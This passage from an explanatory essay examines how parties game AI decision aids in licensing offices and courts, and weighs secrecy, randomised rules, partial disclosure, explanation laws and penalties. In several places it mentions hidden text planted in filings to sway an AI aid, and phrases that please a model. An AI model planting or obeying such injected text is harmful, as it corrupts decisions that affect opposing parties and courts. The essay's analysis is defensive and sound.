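Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of secrecy on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a US site where people lend to each other. Each simulated applicant inferred the rule from a sample of past decisions. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and by about 4 points even when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. With small samples, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have got loans under a published rule were refused. The researchers also used the site's social network to examine what individuals could have learned from their contacts. One woman would have got her loan with her true details,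 but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she inferred the wrong rule, changed her file and lost the loan.

The study simulated the applicants' changes and treated the site's own risk grades as the right answers. Secrecy can also reduce errors. With a published cut-off of 60, undeserving applicants between 40 and 50 get licences. If the office hides the cut-off and everyone guesses 65, those between 40 and 45 give up, which halves the errors.

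The comparison also covers only part of the debate, because the office in this model designs its rule as if applicants will know it, then hides it from them. An office could instead hide an ordinary cut-off of 50, which would produce no errors as long as nobody adapted to it. But if the chain found out the cut-off, it could get licences for bars with true scores as low as 30 while Prado was still guessing.

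*Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle course between disclosing and hiding fairness constraints, such as a requirement to approve equal shares of two groups. The decider publishes a list of possible constraints but hides which one applies. In their model, when the constraints are completely hidden, fewer qualified people succeed and applicants waste more effort. But applicants discover the real constraint by applying repeatedly, which again suits the chain better than Prado.

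### Adding chance to the rule

An office can publish everything and still discourage gaming if its decisions are partly random. Braverman and Garg (2020) show this in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* with an example that is easy to adapt to licences. Of 100 owners, 50 are careful and have a full noise plan, and 50 are careless and have a basic one. A careless owner can buy a full plan for half the licence's value.

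If the office approves only full plans, every careless owner buys one and the office approves all 100 owners. It gets 50 cases right, the same as if it refused everyone. Suppose instead that it approves every full plan and tosses a coin for each basic one. Buying a full plan then raises a careless owner's chance of approval from 50% to 100%, which is worth exactly what the plan costs, so careless owners gain nothing by buying one. The office approves the 50 careful owners and refuses about 25 of the careless ones, so it gets about 75 cases right.

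Chance helps here because no plan is better than a full one, so the office can't raise its standard. Where an office can raise its standard, as with the cut-off of 70, a fixed rule may already be perfectly accurate, and chance saves applicants money instead. Suppose the chance of approval is zero at a score of 40 and rises by 5 percentage points with each point, reaching 100% at 60. An extra point is worth exactly what it costs, so nobody games the score. The office makes errors in 5% of cases, but deserving applicants spend nothing. The cut-off of 70 produces no errors, but a fifth of applicants pay an average of 0.5 each. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and is added to what applicants spend, the total is 0.05 per applicant under the random rule and 0.10 under the fixed rule. Braverman and Garg prove that, under simple assumptions about costs, some rule that gives nobody a reason to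 change their file always does best on this total.

But the office will be tempted to break its promise. Once everyone has filed honestly, it can see which owners have basic plans, and refusing them all would be more accurate than tossing coins. If it refuses them, next year's applicants will buy full plans. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule has this weakness. They also point out that the law may require identical applications to get identical results, so Prado would have good reason to appeal if she lost on a coin toss.

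They suggest using noisy information to avoid both problems. Suppose the office's check is so poor that a basic plan looks full half the time, while a full plan always does. If the office approves whatever looks full, the odds of approval are the same as with the coin, and the office can't break its commitment because it never learns which plans were basic. It is easier for a decider to keep a commitment to see less than a commitment to ignore what it has seen. A noisy check would still be hard to defend in court, where a party can ask why the judge chose the less accurate test.

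Random selection is easier to accept when it is used only to choose which files get a closer look, because an office that audits a random tenth of its certificates still decides every case on the merits.

### What an office can safely publish

Cofone and Strandburg argue that deciders overstate the danger of disclosure. Gaming requires that the aid rely on an input only loosely tied to what the office cares about, and that the party can change that input for less than the expected gain. The party must also know roughly how the aid combines its inputs, because changing one input out of fifty may achieve nothing. If any of these conditions fails, disclosure does little harm.

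Features are therefore safe to publish if they are hard or expensive to fake, or if they change only when the merits change.

| Information | Safe to publish? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What the score predicts, such as complaints in the first year | Yes | The office chooses it, and applicants can't change it |
| Inspection history of the address | Yes, with its weight | It comes from city records |
| Soundproofing certified by a laboratory | Yes, with its weight | An owner who installs it to gain points also makes the bar quieter |
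| Number of door staff promised | The feature, but not its weight | Promising another doorman is free unless someone checks later |
| Self-reported capacity, with a jump at 100 | Not the jump, unless the fire service confirms the figure | One false number is enough |
| Phrases that happen to please the model | No, and the office should stop rewarding them | They have nothing to do with the merits |

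Cofone and Strandburg note that banks already tell borrowers which features count but not the exact weights. Disclosure can even improve a decision aid. They imagine a software company that screens job applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, which anyone can buy. If the company switches to grades in software engineering courses and says so, applicants have a reason to study, and transcripts are hard to forge. They add that a decision-maker using a weak measure has its own reason to argue for secrecy, since disclosure would expose the weakness.

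Their argument is weaker for contested proceedings than for the credit scores and parole decisions they mostly discuss. They set aside false input because most of the data in those decisions comes from third parties, and they accept that people can easily falsify what they supply themselves. In licensing, asylum and litigation, the parties supply most of the file. They also argue that complexity protects against gaming, but an LLM can now rewrite every part of a file at once, so changing many features together is easier than it was in 2019.

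Bambauer and Zarsky, who take no general side, stress that the alternatives to secrecy also harm some people. If the office shifts weight to factors applicants can't easily change, such as the neighbourhood, its errors may fall on owners in poorer areas. If it changes the model often, only the parties with the most resources will keep up.

Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that disclosing variables and weights isn't enough and that deciders should also give key information about the training data. With that information, Prado could ask whether the past cases included any bars like hers. An office should be more careful about disclosing the list of sources its aid searches, since a party who knows the list knows where to plant a text.

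### What the law requires deciders to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that software makes alone. The rule can apply even when a person signs off on the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

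In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the explanation must let the customer understand which of her data the check used and how, and that a formula alone isn't enough. It suggested that saying how much different data would have changed the result might help.

That kind of explanation is also the most useful for gaming. An office can safely tell Prado that a certified back wall would have secured the licence, but saying that a capacity of 99 would have done so invites a lie. An office that must give such explanations therefore has a strong reason to drop or verify any feature it can't safely explain.

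The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers listed high-risk uses, including asylum, visas, public benefits, hiring and aids that help judges apply the law. Decisions on bar licences aren't listed, and an aid that performs only a preparatory task may be exempt, which could exclude many summarising tools. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The right itself isn't in the postponed chapter, but it depends on the definition of high risk there, so it will probably have little effect before then.

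Since September 2020, Brazil's data protection law has let people request a review of fully automated decisions and, subject to trade secrets, the criteria behind them. This does little for litigants because a judge signs every ruling, though the constitution separately requires judges to give reasons. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, by contrast also covers software that only supports an official. It requires federal departments to explain how and why they reached a decision, but it doesn't bind courts or city licensing offices.

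In the US, the duty to explain depends on the field. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that credit reporting law entitles people to learn the main factors that lowered their score, which helps anyone who wants to game it. The same law lets lenders get reports from third parties instead of relying on the applicant's word, which makes gaming harder.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty can deter a party that already knows the rule. Suppose a trick adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning 100,000. On average, it is worth 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000. If the court catches one such trick in ten, the party expects to pay a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 5,000 / 0.10 = 50,000. In general,

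penalty > (added chance of winning × amount at stake) / chance of detection

To deter a trick that gains a party 5,000, the penalty would have to exceed 500,000 if the chance of detection is 1%, but only 10,000 if it is 50%. Courts have to guess that chance, because nobody has a count of the tricks that go undetected.

By this formula, the Parauapebas fine of 10% of the claim deters a trick worth 5% of the claim only if courts catch more than half of such tricks. The legal maximum of 20% would deter it if courts caught more than a quarter.

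The 50,000 figure assumes that a party who is caught keeps the advantage. If the court also dismisses the claim, a much smaller fine is enough to deter the trick. Suppose the party has a 40% chance of winning honestly and a 45% chance with the trick. Honest litigation is then worth 40,000 on average. The trick goes undetected nine times in ten, so using it is worth 0.9 × 45,000 = 40,500 before any fine. The party gains only 500 by using it, so a fine above 5,000, imposed one time in ten, removes the gain. But dismissal punishes the client for the lawyer's trick, and in an asylum case it would be far out of proportion.

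Searching a lawyer's earlier filings is a better way to lower the fine needed to cancel the gain. Suppose a lawyer uses the same trick in 20 cases, each with a 10% chance of detection. The court then has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of catching at least one. If that discovery leads the court to the other 19, a fine of about 5,700 per case is enough. The search works best against reused templates, because the hidden passage is the same in every file.

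The fine needed also depends on who pays it. A lawyer who takes 30% of the winnings gains 1,500 from the trick, so a personal fine above 15,000 deters the lawyer at the same 10% detection rate. The formula may overstate the fine needed to deter most people, since many won't lie even when they would gain from it. Bambauer and Zarsky note that some people refuse on moral or religious grounds, and that laws against false statements in tax returns and company reports produce a lot of mostly truthful data.

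High penalties do more harm when a court punishes an honest party by mistake. If a court wrongly punishes one honest filer in 1,000, a penalty of 50,000 costs each honest filer 50 on average, and fear of it may keep some people from filing at all. A court also cannot fine a party for a true, visible argument that suits the AI aid, so it has to address that problem by testing or replacing the aid.

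### Litigants without money or a lawyer

A fine deters people only up to the amount they can pay. If a litigant has 2,000 to lose and a trick is worth 5,000 to her, no fine will deter her, even if the court catches every trick. A fine of 50,000 could ruin someone with a house and modest savings. Linking fines to income would help avoid ruinous fines, but it would not deter litigants with little to lose.

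When a litigant can't pay, a court can instead disregard the document, require the litigant to ask permission before filing again, or withdraw access to electronic filing, as the Connecticut judge did. None of these measures takes away the litigant's right to be heard, although paper filing is a burden for someone who lives far from the court or has a disability.

People without lawyers are also more likely to be caught with hidden text they didn't know was there, because they depend on free templates and may never have heard of the practice. A filing portal could show them the text its software extracted and ask them to confirm it before they submit. An honest filer would see the stray passage and delete it, and someone who confirmed it could no longer blame the template. This should take little extra work, since the software already extracts the text, and it would not reveal how the aid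 scores a case.

Litigants who represent themselves have the most to gain from disclosure, since a tenant without a lawyer knows only what the court publishes about its decision aid.

### When an opponent can replace secrecy

In a two-party proceeding, the court can rely on the opponent to do some of the checking. If the opponent's scrutiny raises the chance of detection from 10% to 60%, the penalty needed to deter a false report in the example falls from 50,000 to about 8,300. The court can also publish more about its aid, because the opponent can check what is reported. If Prado learns that the score jumps at 100 and reports a capacity of 99, the residents upstairs can check the figure by counting the chairs.

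The residents can do this only if the office gives them Prado's original files, because a printed copy contains no hidden text. They also need to see the aid's summary and its log. The subscribers suing LinkedIn had lawyers and a strong motive, but they couldn't challenge the AI review effectively without its error figures. Secrecy about the aid therefore makes it harder for opposing parties to check its work, and their checks might have made secrecy unnecessary.

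An opponent is a poor substitute when the two sides are unequal. The residents have to fit the case around their jobs, while the chain has a legal department. The employer in Parauapebas never turned up. When one side has tuned its argument to the model, an opponent can only argue the other side of the case.

The office could pick one in twenty unopposed applications at random and have an official argue against them. If each challenge takes an hour, that averages three minutes per unopposed application, and applicants can't tell in advance which files the office will pick. But the deterrent effect is modest. If the official catches 80% of the tricks in those files, the overall chance of detection rises from 10% to 13.6%, and the penalty needed to deter gaming falls from 50,000 to about 37,000.
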